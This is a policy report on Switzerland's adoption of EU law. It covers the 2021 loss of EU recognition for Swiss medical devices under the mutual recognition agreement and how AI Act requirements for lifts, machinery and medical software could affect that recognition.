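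A newer count shows the same shift towards treaty obligations in law, police and justice. Frick (2022), in *Müssen, sollen, wollen* ("Must, should, want"), examined 114 items of parliamentary business in these areas from 1990 to 2020, all with some link to the EU. Frick sorted them by whether Switzerland had to follow an EU rule under a treaty, adapted to one voluntarily, or sought cooperation on its own initiative. Voluntary adaptation made up about 70% of the items before 2004 and about 30% afterwards, when nearly half were treaty obligations. In October 2004 Switzerland had signed its association agreement with Schengen, Europe's area without routine border checks, and this agreement obliges it to keep adopting new Schengen rules. Frick's percentages aren't comparable with Jenni's, because Frick looked only at items that already involved the EU.

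Comparisons with EU members are not very reliable. Other studies put the EU-influenced share of national legislation at just over 10% in Finland and the Netherlands, about 25% in Austria and Germany, and close to 40% in Spain and Liechtenstein. Jenni concludes only that Switzerland is not an outlier. An EU regulation applies directly in Finland, so the Finnish parliament may have nothing to pass, whereas Switzerland needs its own law to get the same rule. A member state with a low percentage can therefore still be subject to a great deal of EU law.

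### Why Switzerland copies

The usual explanation is market access. Swiss firms that have to meet EU rules abroad and different ones at home pay to comply with both, and Epiney (2014), in *«Umsetzungsdruck» und «autonomer Anpassungszwang» aus Brüssel*, names the wish to spare them such disadvantages as a frequent motive. The pattern of copying fits this explanation well. Jenni found the most alignment in economically important fields. Switzerland adapted many product rules to EU standards before the EU accepted them under the MRA, and it revised its chemicals law in 2004 because it wanted the agreement to cover chemicals too.

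However, market access doesn't explain why Switzerland has also aligned parts of its social policy and even its law on fundamental rights, where few exports are at stake. Habit may be part of the reason. Officials have to write a Europe chapter for every bill, and the chapter is easiest to write when there is no conflict to report. Jenni (2015), in *Switzerland's Regulatory European Integration*, compared the frequency of legal alignment with the positions of Swiss parties and with how much voters cared about European integration. Measures that needed parliament's approval, as a group, rose and fell with these indicators, but the copying of EU rules into domestic law did not. This result is consistent with copying being largely routine, but equally consistent with steady economic pressure, so it is stronger evidence against party politics as the cause than for habit. Habit alone also wouldn't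 explain why copying weakened after 2000.

Swiss law may sometimes match EU law because legislators think the EU has a good solution, or because they arrived at a similar one for other reasons. In the 1990s Switzerland had to change many laws to join the World Trade Organization, and it chose changes that satisfied both the WTO and the EU. Similar overlaps occurred with international conventions on cultural property and the protection of children. A researcher who compares only the Swiss and EU texts would find a match in all these cases and could easily overstate the EU's influence.

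The last explanation is that groups inside Switzerland use the EU to get reforms they already want. Swiss politics gives opponents many chances to block a law, yet *Economic regulatory reforms in Switzerland* (2003) found a surprisingly high degree of adjustment to international rules in the 1990s, with competition policy, telecoms and public procurement as its main cases. Switzerland was then in a recession, which gave supporters of liberalisation a domestic argument for reform, and the EU's single market gave them a model.

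Employees and consumers also gained something. Swisslex included an act that for the first time guaranteed employees a say in their companies, and the debate about the EEA led to product liability and a consumer's right to withdraw from certain contracts. Jenni suggests that groups able to force a referendum could demand higher social standards in return for opening the economy. There were far fewer such changes than economic ones, so this bargaining helps explain who got what from the reforms, but not how much EU law Switzerland copied overall.

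Market access is the motive with the best evidence, especially for product and financial law. The other motives are hard to separate, partly because Europe is such a sensitive subject in Switzerland that official documents are often vague about whether, and why, a bill follows EU law.

### The democratic objection

When Switzerland copies an EU law, it adopts a text that EU governments and the European Parliament negotiated without it. The Swiss parliament gets involved only after the main choices have been made. The political scientist Dieter Freiburghaus asked in the title of a 2004 article whether this adaptation to EU law was really "heteronomous", meaning governed from outside.

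Switzerland can still refuse to follow EU law. Parliament may amend or reject any bill, and citizens can force a popular vote on a federal act by collecting enough signatures. Legislators have used this freedom to keep their own rule on patented imports and, when they tightened competition law in the 1990s, to stop short of the EU's version. The Schengen agreement leaves much less room, since Switzerland has to adopt each new rule or end the cooperation. Frick doubts that the agreement took away much freedom, because in practice Switzerland often had little choice before it either.

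This reply works better for acts than for ordinances, because the government enacts ordinances itself and voters can't call a referendum on them. The government also doesn't publish its compatibility checks, so people may not find out that a rule came from the EU, which makes it hard for them to use a right of refusal.

Swiss voters can reject a finished act, but this right only partly answers the objection because it doesn't give them a part in writing the text. Rejecting an act also does little for exporters, who still have to meet EU rules. The objection is therefore strongest in product law, where diverging from EU rules is expensive, and weakest in a field like value added tax, where Switzerland openly keeps its own rates.

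### No right to recognition

Because autonomous adaptation is unilateral, it gives Switzerland no right to have the EU recognise its copied rules. The Swiss government acknowledged in its 2006 report that copying EU law can lower trade barriers and reduce distortions of competition but can't secure access to the EU market.

In finance, for example, the European Commission makes an equivalent legal and supervisory framework a core condition for recognition (Contratto, 2016), which has greatly increased the pressure on non-EU countries to align their rules with the EU's. Meeting this condition makes a country eligible, but the Commission still decides whether to grant recognition. If the EU wants something else from Switzerland, it can withhold recognition even when their laws match, as it did with medical devices in 2021.

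## What happened when the EU stopped recognising Swiss medical devices?

Until 26 May 2021, a Swiss maker of hip implants could sell in Germany on almost the same terms as a German competitor. It needed only one conformity assessment for both markets and no representative in the EU. From that day, the EU treated it like a manufacturer from any other third country, although Switzerland had rewritten its device law to match the EU's new one and both laws took effect that same day.

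### Updating the MRA

Medical devices are one of 20 product sectors in the mutual recognition agreement (MRA). Together these sectors account for 76% of Switzerland's exports of industrial products to the EU, according to the Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). The treaty's annex has a chapter for each sector, which lists the two sides' laws, the bodies that may assess products and the authorities that appoint those bodies (Swiss Confederation, *Abkommen über die gegenseitige Anerkennung von Konformitätsbewertungen*, 1999, official German text).

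Each side must tell the other about planned changes to these laws and give written notice of new provisions at least 60 days before they take effect. The Joint Committee then examines what the changes mean for the agreement, but it can update a chapter only if both sides agree. Complaints also go to the committee, which must look for a solution but can't impose one, and the treaty doesn't provide for a court or arbitrator.

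Leaving a chapter out of date is also a much smaller step than terminating the MRA. If either side terminates it, all seven agreements in the first bilateral package, including the one on free movement, lapse after six months. If a chapter isn't updated, only the sector with the new law loses recognition.

The committee last updated the agreement in 2017, according to *Vertiefungsstudie MRA Fallbeispiel Medizinprodukte* (Eichler, Apreda and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm INFRAS for the Swiss economic secretariat, SECO.

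### A new device law and an unsigned agreement

The EU tightened its device law after several incidents in which devices harmed people. The resulting Medical Device Regulation covers more products than the old rules and gives each device an identification number. Manufacturers must manage risks over a product's whole life, and notified bodies must meet higher standards. The EU adopted the regulation in 2017 and planned to apply it from May 2020, but postponed this by a year because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The Swiss government issued its matching ordinance in July 2020.

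The EU and Switzerland had been negotiating a framework agreement since 2014. It would have covered five existing treaties: the MRA and those on free movement of people, agricultural products, air transport and land transport. In these fields, Switzerland would have had to adopt new EU law as it appeared, and both sides would have interpreted the rules the same way. The draft also contained limits on state subsidies and a procedure for settling disputes.

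According to Swiss Medtech, the industry's trade association, the EU announced in late 2018 that it would not conclude new agreements with Switzerland or update existing ones until the two sides had initialled this agreement. From April 2019 the association advised its members to prepare for both outcomes.

### Spring 2021

On 30 March 2021, with two months to go, the Commission proposed that certificates already issued in Switzerland under the old law should stay valid in the EU for a transitional period, until 26 May 2024 at the latest. Certificates issued in the EU would get the same treatment in Switzerland. This would have protected products already on sale but not new ones. The European Commission's *Message EU Switzerland MRA Information from the Commission* (2021) states that there would be no update for certificates under the new regulation without "substantial progress on the Swiss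 side" towards signing the framework agreement.

By early May the two sides had still not agreed on the offer. European manufacturers were worried too, and on 7 May their industry association, MedTech Europe, asked in its *Letter and call for action on EU and Switzerland* (2021) that holders of Swiss certificates benefit in full from the transitional period that the new regulation gave to certificates issued in the EU. On 19 May the Swiss government adopted emergency changes to its ordinance. Until then, according to Sidley's *Swiss medical devices regulation federal council issues last minute changes* (2021), manufacturers had not known what Swiss law would require of them a week later.

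On 26 May the Federal Council announced that it would not sign the framework agreement and ended the talks. Its reasons included the protection of Swiss wages and the rules on state aid, according to Casus Consulting's *Swexit update Switzerland is a third country for medical devices*. On the same day, the European Commission announced the loss of recognition in its *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021).

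The fate of the transitional offer that day is less clear. Delfosse (2021), in *Die Schweiz als Drittstaat*, a presentation for Swiss Medtech, noted that negotiators had reached an agreement at two in the afternoon, with the outcome "unsure". The Commission wrote that Switzerland and the EU had not agreed in time. The two sides also disagreed about what the unamended MRA still covered, particularly for devices with certificates under the old law. The MRA has a clause that protects existing certificates, but it applies when the agreement itself ends, which had not happened. The Commission took the stricter view and stopped recognising existing Swiss certificates at once.

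The EU stopped recognising Swiss in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests, a year later. A separate new EU regulation for them applied from 26 May 2022, and the old part of the chapter remained valid until then. Two days before the deadline, the Commission confirmed in another notice that this part would lapse. Swiss Medtech, the industry association, wrote in *Notice from the European Commission* that there were "no positive surprises".

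### What exporters had to do

Swiss manufacturers now needed an authorised representative and an importer in the EU, and had to put the representative's details on their labels. For new medium- and high-risk devices, they also needed a certificate from a notified body in the EU.

Most Swiss manufacturers already had a certificate from an EU body. Of the about 500 active at the time, only around 50 relied on Swiss certificates, according to Swiss Medtech figures that Eichler and colleagues cite. The loss of recognition was far more serious for these 50, because they could not sell a device in the EU until an EU body had certified it. Three of the 14 manufacturers in the INFRAS study had to switch to an EU body. They temporarily lost 5 to 25% of their annual turnover, in some cases for up to three years, and one put four employees on short-time work.

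The Swiss certificates came from SQS, the only Swiss body that assessed medical devices. SQS told the researchers that it would lose nearly CHF 5 million in revenue and had written off CHF 2.5 million of investment. It stopped monitoring its certificates under the old law in September 2024 and planned to leave the device business after March 2025. Starting again would take at least three years and cost CHF 3 to 5 million. SQS would also need specialists with no ties to manufacturers, and they are hard to find in a small country where most experts work in research or for the industry. SQS said it would not return even if the EU recognised Swiss certificates again.

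This matters most to start-ups. They need a new certificate for a new product in any case, and their investors care how soon it can go on sale. According to the study, SQS had been faster and less bureaucratic than notified bodies in the EU.

### Switzerland's rules for imports

Switzerland continued to accept devices with an EU conformity assessment, which it could do without the EU's consent. But the EU accepts assessments from another country only if it has a treaty with that country, according to a Swiss consultation document published by Demokratis. Without Switzerland's one-sided recognition, all 660 manufacturers registered there would have needed two assessments for products they sold in both markets, and foreign manufacturers would have needed an extra one for Switzerland.

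But the government did require foreign manufacturers to appoint a Swiss authorised representative. Companies also had to register with Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator for medicines and devices, and report serious incidents to it. Swissmedic explained in *New regulations applicable to medical devices as of 26 May 2021* (2021) that it needed these measures to keep monitoring the market without access to the EU's network. Previously, it could turn to the manufacturer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU.

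The deadline for appointing a representative ranged from the end of 2021 for the riskiest devices to July 2022 for the simplest, which gave most suppliers more than a year. Delfosse estimated that about 5,000 foreign manufacturers supplied Switzerland and that only about 120 Swiss firms were likely to represent them, so each firm would have to take on more than 40. Each appointment required a written contract, an agreement on liability and access to technical files, even though Switzerland's population is only 2% of the EU's.

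Swiss Medtech considered these rules a bigger threat than the EU's. According to Weltzentrum der Medizintechnik's *Patient care in Switzerland*, the association complained later in 2021 that the Swiss government had made the EU's law stricter, and that a few changes to the ordinance could greatly reduce the looming supply problem. It argued that although the EU had caused the loss of recognition, Switzerland alone decided how hard it was to import a device.

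Switzerland also kept copying EU law. According to the law firm MME (2021), the government expected the two laws to remain equivalent, which would allow a later update of the MRA. The EU extended its transitional periods in March 2023 after finding that they were too short, and Switzerland did the same that November. High-risk devices with old certificates now have until the end of 2027 and other devices until the end of 2028, according to the Federal Office of Public Health's *Medical devices legislation*.

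### What it cost

Swiss Medtech published its estimate of the costs on the day recognition ended. It had surveyed about 20 firms and expected exporters' extra administrative costs to equal 2% of their sales to the EU at first, and 1.4% a year after that. Delfosse added figures for importers.

In late 2024, Eichler and colleagues interviewed 14 manufacturers and 12 importers for about half an hour each. They asked what the firms had paid, and asked them to separate the effects of lost recognition from those of the stricter law. They then multiplied the average cost per franc of sales by the sector's trade in 2021 and 2022. For manufacturers, one-off costs averaged about 0.5% of sales to the EU, and yearly costs about 0.12%.

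| Estimate | Who pays | One-off cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Medtech, before the event | Exporters | CHF 114 million | CHF 75 million |
| Delfosse, for Swiss Medtech, June 2021 | Importers | Over CHF 50 million | Over CHF 30 million |
| Eichler and colleagues, three years later | Exporters | CHF 31.5 million | CHF 7.5 million |
| Eichler and colleagues, three years later | Importers | CHF 39 million | CHF 21 million |

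The forecast of exporters' yearly costs was ten times the later estimate. Firms may have feared the worst in 2020, or given high figures while they still hoped to influence the negotiations. Some had also followed the association's advice and prepared early, which would have brought their costs below the forecast.

The later figures could be too low. Only 18% of the manufacturers and 12% of the importers the researchers contacted agreed to talk, and firms that had left the Swiss market could not be included. The researchers also left out one manufacturer's very high costs for switching to an EU certificate, because they would have dominated the average. Neither estimate includes lost sales. An earlier survey, described in Swiss Medtech's *Trade barrier for Swiss medical devices costs time and money*, estimated lost sales at about CHF 1 billion over three years, assuming products would reach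 the EU market a year late on average.

Both samples are small, so the totals are rough, but the later study has the advantage of being based on costs that firms said they had already paid. SECO also seems unlikely to have wanted a low figure, since the Swiss government is now asking parliament to approve a package that would restore recognition.

Costs as a share of EU sales varied widely between firms. The yearly cost was around 1% for manufacturers with fewer than 50 employees and at most 0.06% for those with more than 250. A quarter of the manufacturers had one-off costs of at least 9.3% of their EU sales, and a quarter had yearly costs of at least 2.3%. The EU representative accounted for about 80% of manufacturers' yearly costs. A large company can usually give this job to a subsidiary in the EU, while a small one has to pay an outsider.

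Importers' yearly costs were nearly three times those of exporters in this estimate. Much of the importers' spending went on the representatives, labels and checks that Swiss law required. Switzerland's response may therefore have been the most expensive part of the episode for companies, although Swissmedic would argue that the EU had left Switzerland little choice.

The new regulation cost companies much more than the loss of recognition did. Delfosse estimated the increase from the stricter rules at 8% of a device's cost, compared with 2% for the EU representative on exported devices. In an industry survey reported in bluewin's *Swiss medtech sector remains on course for growth despite EU hurdles* (2024), 80% of companies had hired staff to deal with the regulation and 60% had moved people out of research and development. German and French manufacturers have to follow the same regulation,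 and Swiss ones would have had these costs even under an updated MRA.

### Trade after 2021

Exports to the EU held up after recognition ended. Swiss Medtech put them at CHF 5.2 billion a year at the time, and customs data for 2023 show device exports of about CHF 12 billion, half of them to the EU. The two figures may not cover exactly the same products, so the apparent increase of about CHF 800 million is only rough. The SME Portal's *Swiss medtech industry continues to grow*, which relies on Swiss Medtech's survey of 470 companies, reports that the sector's revenue grew from CHF 20.8 billion in 2021 to 23.4 billion in 2023. Employment rose by 4,200 over the same two years. Nobody knows how much faster the sector would have grown with recognition.

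About two thirds of the manufacturers interviewed for the INFRAS study kept selling the same products to the EU in similar quantities. One of the others found shipping through an EU importer slow and expensive. It lost a whole group of customers and about 20% of its turnover for good, and cut two jobs. Three manufacturers stopped exporting certain products to the EU.

A third of the manufacturers considered moving production or distribution to the EU, and two did. One of these moves eliminated several dozen jobs in Switzerland. All the small firms that considered moving decided against it.

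When the researchers asked about competitiveness, ten of the 14 manufacturers reported no change, two said they were somewhat weaker and two much weaker. gfs.bern's *Medtech members back the Switzerland-EU package* (August 2025) reported that 60% of the 323 companies surveyed had a rather high or very high extra burden, and that 77% thought the loss of recognition had made Switzerland less competitive as a location. Swiss Medtech, which commissioned that survey, supported the package. Both results can be right, because a company may be coping well itself and still expect foreign investors to choose the EU over Switzerland.

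### Products and hospitals

Swiss Medtech's forecasts of shortages were too pessimistic. In June 2021 Delfosse feared that foreign manufacturers would stop supplying a quarter of imported devices, worth CHF 1.5 billion. Later that year the association warned that one in eight devices used in Switzerland would disappear and leave widespread gaps from the second half of 2022. In June 2022 the government considered supply guaranteed but had officials check whether more measures were needed, according to Walder Wyss' *Supply of medical devices is guaranteed* (2022).

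Some products did disappear. Soon after the change, Swiss Medtech estimated that the loss of recognition alone had removed 15% of imported products from the market. The diagnostics industry's association estimated that its sector had lost about 5% of its products for the same reason and another 5% because of the stricter law. Swissmedic doubts that anyone can separate the two causes so neatly. It thinks manufacturers dropped products mainly because the new regulation required new certificates, which were often not worth the money for old or rarely used devices. Switzerland had no register of the devices on its market, so there is no official count of withdrawn devices to settle the matter.

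About half the importers in the INFRAS study had to stop importing at least one product, at least temporarily, because the manufacturer hadn't appointed a Swiss representative. Most found substitutes, but one lost about half its range. Importers worried most about cheap niche products that hospitals rarely order but a patient may urgently need, since a manufacturer has little reason to appoint a representative for a few sales a year.

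Hospitals spent a lot of time looking for alternatives to discontinued products, according to Swissmedic, but so did hospitals in the EU, which suggests that the stricter law was the main cause. The association of hospital pharmacists considered the effect of the lost recognition so small that it saw no need for a detailed interview. Medical laboratories complained that certain specialised tests were no longer available, but it's unclear whether the stricter law or the lost recognition was responsible. Concern about supply also led parliament to vote in 2022 for admitting devices approved outside Europe.

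Prices offer little evidence either way. Swiss producer prices for medical and dental equipment rose by about 1.9% in the first half of 2021 and fell back by the end of the year. German prices, converted into francs, rose by about 1.7% in the same six months, so the loss of recognition probably didn't cause the Swiss rise. German prices then fell further than Swiss prices, which Eichler and colleagues treat as a possible first sign of an effect. But their comparison ends in December 2021, before most suppliers needed a Swiss representative.

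### A regulator on its own

Swissmedic lost its place in the EU's system for monitoring devices. It has no official access to Eudamed, the EU's device database, where authorities share information with one another before publishing it, if they publish it at all. It also had to leave 14 working groups in which national authorities discuss how to apply the new rules. Switzerland still tries to match EU practice but has to infer it from public documents.

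Investigations have also become slower. Previously, if Swissmedic suspected a fault in a device from Italy, it could coordinate with the Italian authority, which dealt with the manufacturer directly. Now it has to go through Swiss representatives and importers, and a single product may have several. By October 2024, Swissmedic had 1,095 representatives to supervise. It told the researchers that it had seen no sign of unsafe products staying on the market longer in Switzerland than in the EU, but it needed more staff to achieve this.

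Swissmedic estimated the extra work at about 19 full-time jobs, or CHF 4.6 million a year. It is also spending about CHF 6 million on a Swiss device database that will eventually hold some four million products. Manufacturers and their representatives have had to register products in it since July 2026, with a six-month transition period. Taxpayers have paid for most of this so far. INTERFACE's *RFA Aufsichtsabgabe Medizinprodukte* (2026), a study of a possible supervision fee for the industry, found that the federal contribution no longer covers the roughly CHF 24 million a year that Swissmedic spends on overseeing devices. The study attributes the rising cost to both the stricter rules and the lack of an updated agreement with the EU.

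### The two sides' arguments

The Commission called the dispute "fundamentally a level playing field issue". In its view, the MRA gives Swiss companies access to the single market, so they should compete under the same rules as companies inside it, including rules on subsidies. It could also argue that matching laws are not enough, because somebody has to make sure that they still match after the next amendment and that courts on both sides interpret them the same way. The Swisscom ruling shows that this concern is reasonable, though that case was about competition law, not the MRA. The Commission could add that it had given more than two years' warning and offered a transition.

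Swiss officials and companies thought the EU was withholding a routine update for political reasons. Switzerland had adopted equivalent rules on time, and the Commission didn't criticise their content in its notice. The framework agreement also dealt with subsidies and the free movement of workers, which have little to do with the safety of medical devices. Peter Biedermann, then managing director of Swiss Medtech, called the update "purely a question of political will" on both sides, and the association complained that its industry was being used tactically in the negotiations.

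The Swiss are right that the obstacle was political, and the Commission never really hid this. But the treaty gave them little to enforce. It does not oblige either side to agree to an update, even if refusing one for unrelated reasons arguably defeats the purpose of the Joint Committee's examination.

The EU also had less need to settle quickly. According to the trade article *EU-Switzerland*, the EU took 46% of Switzerland's device exports and supplied 54% of its device imports, while Switzerland supplied only 10% of the EU's device imports and took 5% of its device exports. The Swiss-EU package would update the chapter and let Switzerland take such disputes to arbitration, but it still needs ratification. The Federal Council acknowledges that, until then, Switzerland has no means of asserting its rights in the dispute over medical devices.

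## Will AI products need mutual recognition, and can Switzerland get it?

From August 2028, a Swiss company that sells a lift or a surgical device in the EU will have to prove that any AI the product relies on for safety meets EU requirements. Mutual recognition would let the company prove this in Switzerland. To get it, Switzerland needs its own AI requirements for these products and the EU's agreement to list them in the mutual recognition agreement (MRA). It currently has neither. The MRA also has no chapter for software sold on its own, such as a hiring tool, but that gap matters less than it seems.

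### AI inside regulated products

For most regulated products, the EU includes AI in the product's own safety assessment. When an assessor checks a lift under the EU's lift law, the same assessment has to cover the AI Act's requirements. These requirements apply if the product law provides for an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety part of the product or the product itself. They would cover a system that decides whether the doors can close without trapping someone, but not one that saves passengers time by predicting where they are waiting.

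In 2024, the Federal Office of Justice analysed what this means for the MRA in a chapter of its *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung*, with contributions from BAKOM, the federal communications office. The chapter lists 12 of the MRA's 20 sectors as ones where the AI Act is also relevant. The EU has since moved one of these sectors, machinery, from one list in the Act to another.

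| Where the EU puts the AI requirements | MRA sectors |
|---|---|
| In the AI Act, which applies alongside the product law (Section A of its Annex I) | Medical devices, lifts, radio and telecoms equipment, toys, pressure equipment, gas appliances and boilers, protective equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, cableways |
| In the product law itself (Section B) | Machinery (since July 2026), motor vehicles, farm and forestry tractors |
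| Neither | The other eight, such as construction products |

In every Section A sector except medical devices, a Swiss body can still assess the product under the MRA. But as long as the MRA's annex doesn't mention the AI Act, an EU body has to assess the AI. The manufacturer also has to appoint a representative in the EU, and the packaging has to show the importer's contact details. BAKOM describes these requirements as new technical barriers to trade. They affect only products with high-risk AI, so a Swiss lift without any would keep its recognition. A manufacturer of a lift with such AI would probably give the whole job to the EU body instead of paying two assessors, and Swiss assessment bodies would lose the business.

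Some product laws let manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess their products themselves instead of using an outside assessor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, confirms that they keep this option when the product contains high-risk AI, though they would still need the representative.

Article 39 of the AI Act allows assessment bodies in non-EU countries to do the work of notified bodies if the EU has an agreement with their country and they meet the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. The MRA is the obvious agreement, but Swiss bodies can't use it for AI until its annex covers AI.

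Assessment bodies also face a deadline. Under the Omnibus, bodies that already hold an EU designation for a Section A product law may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products apply, and the bodies will then need a designation under the AI Act as well. It is unclear whether a Swiss body that the EU recognises for lifts could use this temporary permission. If it can't, its EU competitors will be able to start assessing AI earlier.

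According to BAKOM, to remove the new barriers completely, Switzerland would have to align its product rules with the relevant parts of the AI Act and get the MRA extended to cover them. A Swiss AI law modelled on the EU's would not be enough, because the EU would go on rejecting Swiss assessments of AI until the agreement changed. Swiss medical device makers have been in this position since 2021. Extending the MRA first would not work either, because there would be no Swiss requirements for the annex to list.

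### Why machinery and medical devices now differ

Until July 2026, the AI Act applied in the same way to AI in machinery and AI in medical devices. The Omnibus then left the AI requirements for machinery to the machinery law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, machine makers won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* describes a full exemption from direct application of the AI Act for machinery, but only a "more limited mechanism" for devices. The Act still applies directly to devices, but the Commission may lift particular duties where product law already protects people equally well. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

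That decision could matter a good deal in Switzerland, because Swiss device law already matches the EU's. Each AI Act duty that the Commission drops as a duplicate narrows the gap between Swiss and EU law. The articles it may limit include the one requiring an authorised representative, a requirement that EU device law also contains. The Commission might conclude that one representative is enough, though nothing obliges it to.

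### Software sold on its own

The MRA covers industrial products for which the EU has common rules and requires a conformity assessment. High-risk hiring or credit-scoring software meets the last two conditions, but no chapter of the agreement mentions it. Switzerland and the EU could add a chapter, since the agreement has already grown from 15 sectors to 20. Like an update to an existing chapter, this would require the EU's consent and Swiss rules equivalent to the EU's.

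For most of this software, though, recognition of assessments would save little, because the provider does the assessment itself and can do it in Switzerland. A new chapter would mainly be useful if it also removed the need for an EU representative. Appointing one is a real cost for a small vendor, but a much smaller burden than having to wait for a foreign assessor before selling.

### An example: software that reads scans

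Suppose a company in Bern with 30 employees makes software that marks possible tumours on lung scans, and sells CHF 5 million of it a year in the EU. Because the software is itself a medical device and needs a certificate from a notified body, it will also be a high-risk AI system. From August 2028, the assessment of a new product must cover the AI requirements too. The assessor will want to know, for example, which patients' scans the company used to train the software and how a radiologist can overrule it.

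| | Device chapter stays out of date | Chapter updated for device law only | Chapter updated for device law and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can assess it | EU body | EU body, at least for the AI | EU or Swiss body |
| EU representative | Needed under both laws | Needed under the AI Act | Not needed |

If the chapter stays as it is, the company needs an EU certificate, an importer and a representative. One firm can presumably represent it under both laws, so the AI Act may not double the cost. In the INFRAS study of the 2021 loss of recognition, manufacturers of this size spent around 1% of their EU sales a year as a result. For the Bern company that would be about CHF 50,000, most of it probably for the representative.

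An update that covered only device law would look like a return to the situation before 2021. The company would save its importer's costs and perhaps part of its representative's fee, but it would still need a representative for the AI. It could sell in Germany on the same terms as a German competitor only if the update also covered AI.

Even then, it would probably get its certificate from an EU body, since SQS, the only Swiss body for medical devices, doesn't plan to return to this work. The fee and waiting time would therefore be much the same in every column of the table. The difference is a manageable yearly cost for an established company, but a start-up loses more because it can no longer turn to a faster local assessor.

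In Switzerland the company can sell the software with its EU certificate whatever happens to the chapter. It could also make a Swiss version without the AI checks, but that would hardly be profitable in such a small market.

### Machinery in January 2027

On 20 January 2027, a new Machinery Regulation will replace the EU directive that the MRA's machinery chapter relies on. There is no transition period. SGS's *EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2025), a guide by a certification company, points out that manufacturers can't switch early because they can't issue a declaration under the new law before that day.

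The new law covers software, AI and cybersecurity as well as moving parts. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but they need a notified body if a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when somebody comes too close, depends on machine learning that can change the system's behaviour.

If the machinery chapter isn't updated, Swiss machine makers will face what medical device makers faced in 2021. The Federal Council gives the example of a medium-sized company that makes machine tools for the optical industry. It sells about a fifth of its output in Switzerland and most of the rest in Italy and Germany. Unlike its American competitor, the company doesn't currently need an importer or representative in the EU, or have to print their details on its machines. It would lose this advantage without an updated chapter.

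The Federal Council adds that companies would have to obtain a conformity assessment from the EU. This would be a new burden only where the law requires an outside assessor, since a manufacturer that may assess its own machine doesn't need anyone to recognise a Swiss certificate. Most machine makers would therefore be less affected than the device makers that depended on SQS. The exceptions would include companies that use machine learning for safety functions, which are also the most likely to be developing new products.

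The two sides' interim agreement is vague. In a joint declaration signed in June 2025, they promised to work closely together until the Swiss-EU package takes effect, and to discuss how to apply the MRA with companies' needs in mind. The declaration, as the Federal Council described it in March 2026, doesn't promise an update for machinery or any other sector. MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026) noted that same month that the existing framework would stay unchanged until both sides had ratified the package. Ratification can't happen by 20 January because the Swiss parliament is still debating the package.

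So the EU can again choose whether to update a chapter, because no treaty rule compels it to. It has more reason to do so than in 2021. Switzerland has now signed the kind of agreement that the EU wanted then, and EU factories buy Swiss machine tools. But the EU could reply that Switzerland has not yet ratified the agreement. Withholding the update before a Swiss vote would be risky. It would show exporters what they might lose if voters rejected the agreement, but it would also give opponents a new example of EU pressure.

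Whatever happens in January, the chapter will need another update by August 2028, when the AI requirements for machinery apply. Such frequent changes are the practical reason for a treaty that updates the MRA automatically, or nearly so.

### What the Swiss-EU package would change

The package would update the MRA's annex and require Switzerland and the EU to add new EU laws to the agreement when they fall within the areas it covers. At the moment, either side can block an update for any reason. The new process, called dynamic adoption, wouldn't be fully automatic, because the Joint Committee would still have to decide and Switzerland would still follow its own procedures, including a referendum if the change requires a new federal act.

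For the MRA, Switzerland would use what the Federal Council calls the equivalence method. Switzerland would write its own provisions, but they would have to achieve the result the EU law aims at. In some other agreements, the EU's text would apply directly. The existing exception for prepackaged goods would remain. Switzerland would also take part in EU market surveillance, in which authorities look for unsafe products and remove them from sale. Swissmedic lost this kind of cooperation for medical devices in 2021.

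**A say in drafting.** Switzerland would gain the right to take part when the EU drafts laws that Switzerland would later have to adopt. Its experts could put forward Swiss interests but not vote, much like experts from the EEA states. The Federal Council's *Swiss–EU package* (2025) proposes involving the cantons closely where a law affects their responsibilities, and giving parliamentary committees more information. For AI, the right to take part will probably come too late to influence the first round of rules. The Commission must decide by August 2027 which duties to drop for medical devices, and finish the machinery requirements in time for August 2028.

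**Arbitration.** Disputes would first go to the Joint Committee, as they do now. According to the protocol published by the Council of the EU, the committee would have to look for a solution to any difficulty in interpreting the agreement or an EU law listed in it. If it found none within three months, either side could take the case to an arbitration tribunal, with each side appointing the same number of arbitrators. If the tribunal needed an interpretation of EU law to decide the case, it would have to ask the EU's Court of Justice for one. That interpretation would bind the tribunal, which would still decide the case itself.

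Opponents object that this makes one side's court the judge. The objection has some force in product law, because much of the MRA consists of references to EU laws and many disputes would involve their meaning. But it would have mattered little in the dispute over medical devices, which was about whether the EU could refuse an update for unrelated reasons. Nobody disagreed about what the device regulation required, so arbitrators could probably have answered that question without the court.

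**Limits on retaliation.** If one side didn't comply with a tribunal ruling that it had broken the rules, the other could take proportionate compensatory measures, such as suspending part of an agreement. The tribunal could review whether the measures were proportionate, and they could not take effect for at least three months. The EU could no longer drop a sector from the MRA just because negotiations on something else were going badly.

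If Switzerland lost a case and declined to comply, the EU could take compensatory measures in the agreement in dispute or in another of the single-market agreements. A dispute about the free movement of people could therefore still lead to machine makers losing mutual recognition. Compared with 2021, industry would get more warning and a legal remedy, but not complete protection from disputes unrelated to its products.

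### Would Switzerland have to adopt the AI Act?

The package would not oblige Switzerland to adopt the AI Act as a whole. According to the Federal Council, the changes to the MRA currently require no changes to Swiss law. Whether a particular AI requirement would later require such changes would depend on which EU law contains it.

The duty would be fairly clear for machinery, which the MRA already covers. The EU will put its AI requirements for machinery in the Machinery Regulation, so Switzerland would have to adopt equivalent ones to keep the MRA's machinery chapter up to date. An amendment that EU legislators made to reduce paperwork for machine builders could therefore bring part of the EU's AI rules into Swiss law without Switzerland deciding whether to copy the AI Act. The Swiss government regulates machinery by ordinance, so voters probably couldn't call a referendum on the new requirements.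 The same reasoning would apply to cars and tractors once the EU adds AI requirements to the laws that cover them.

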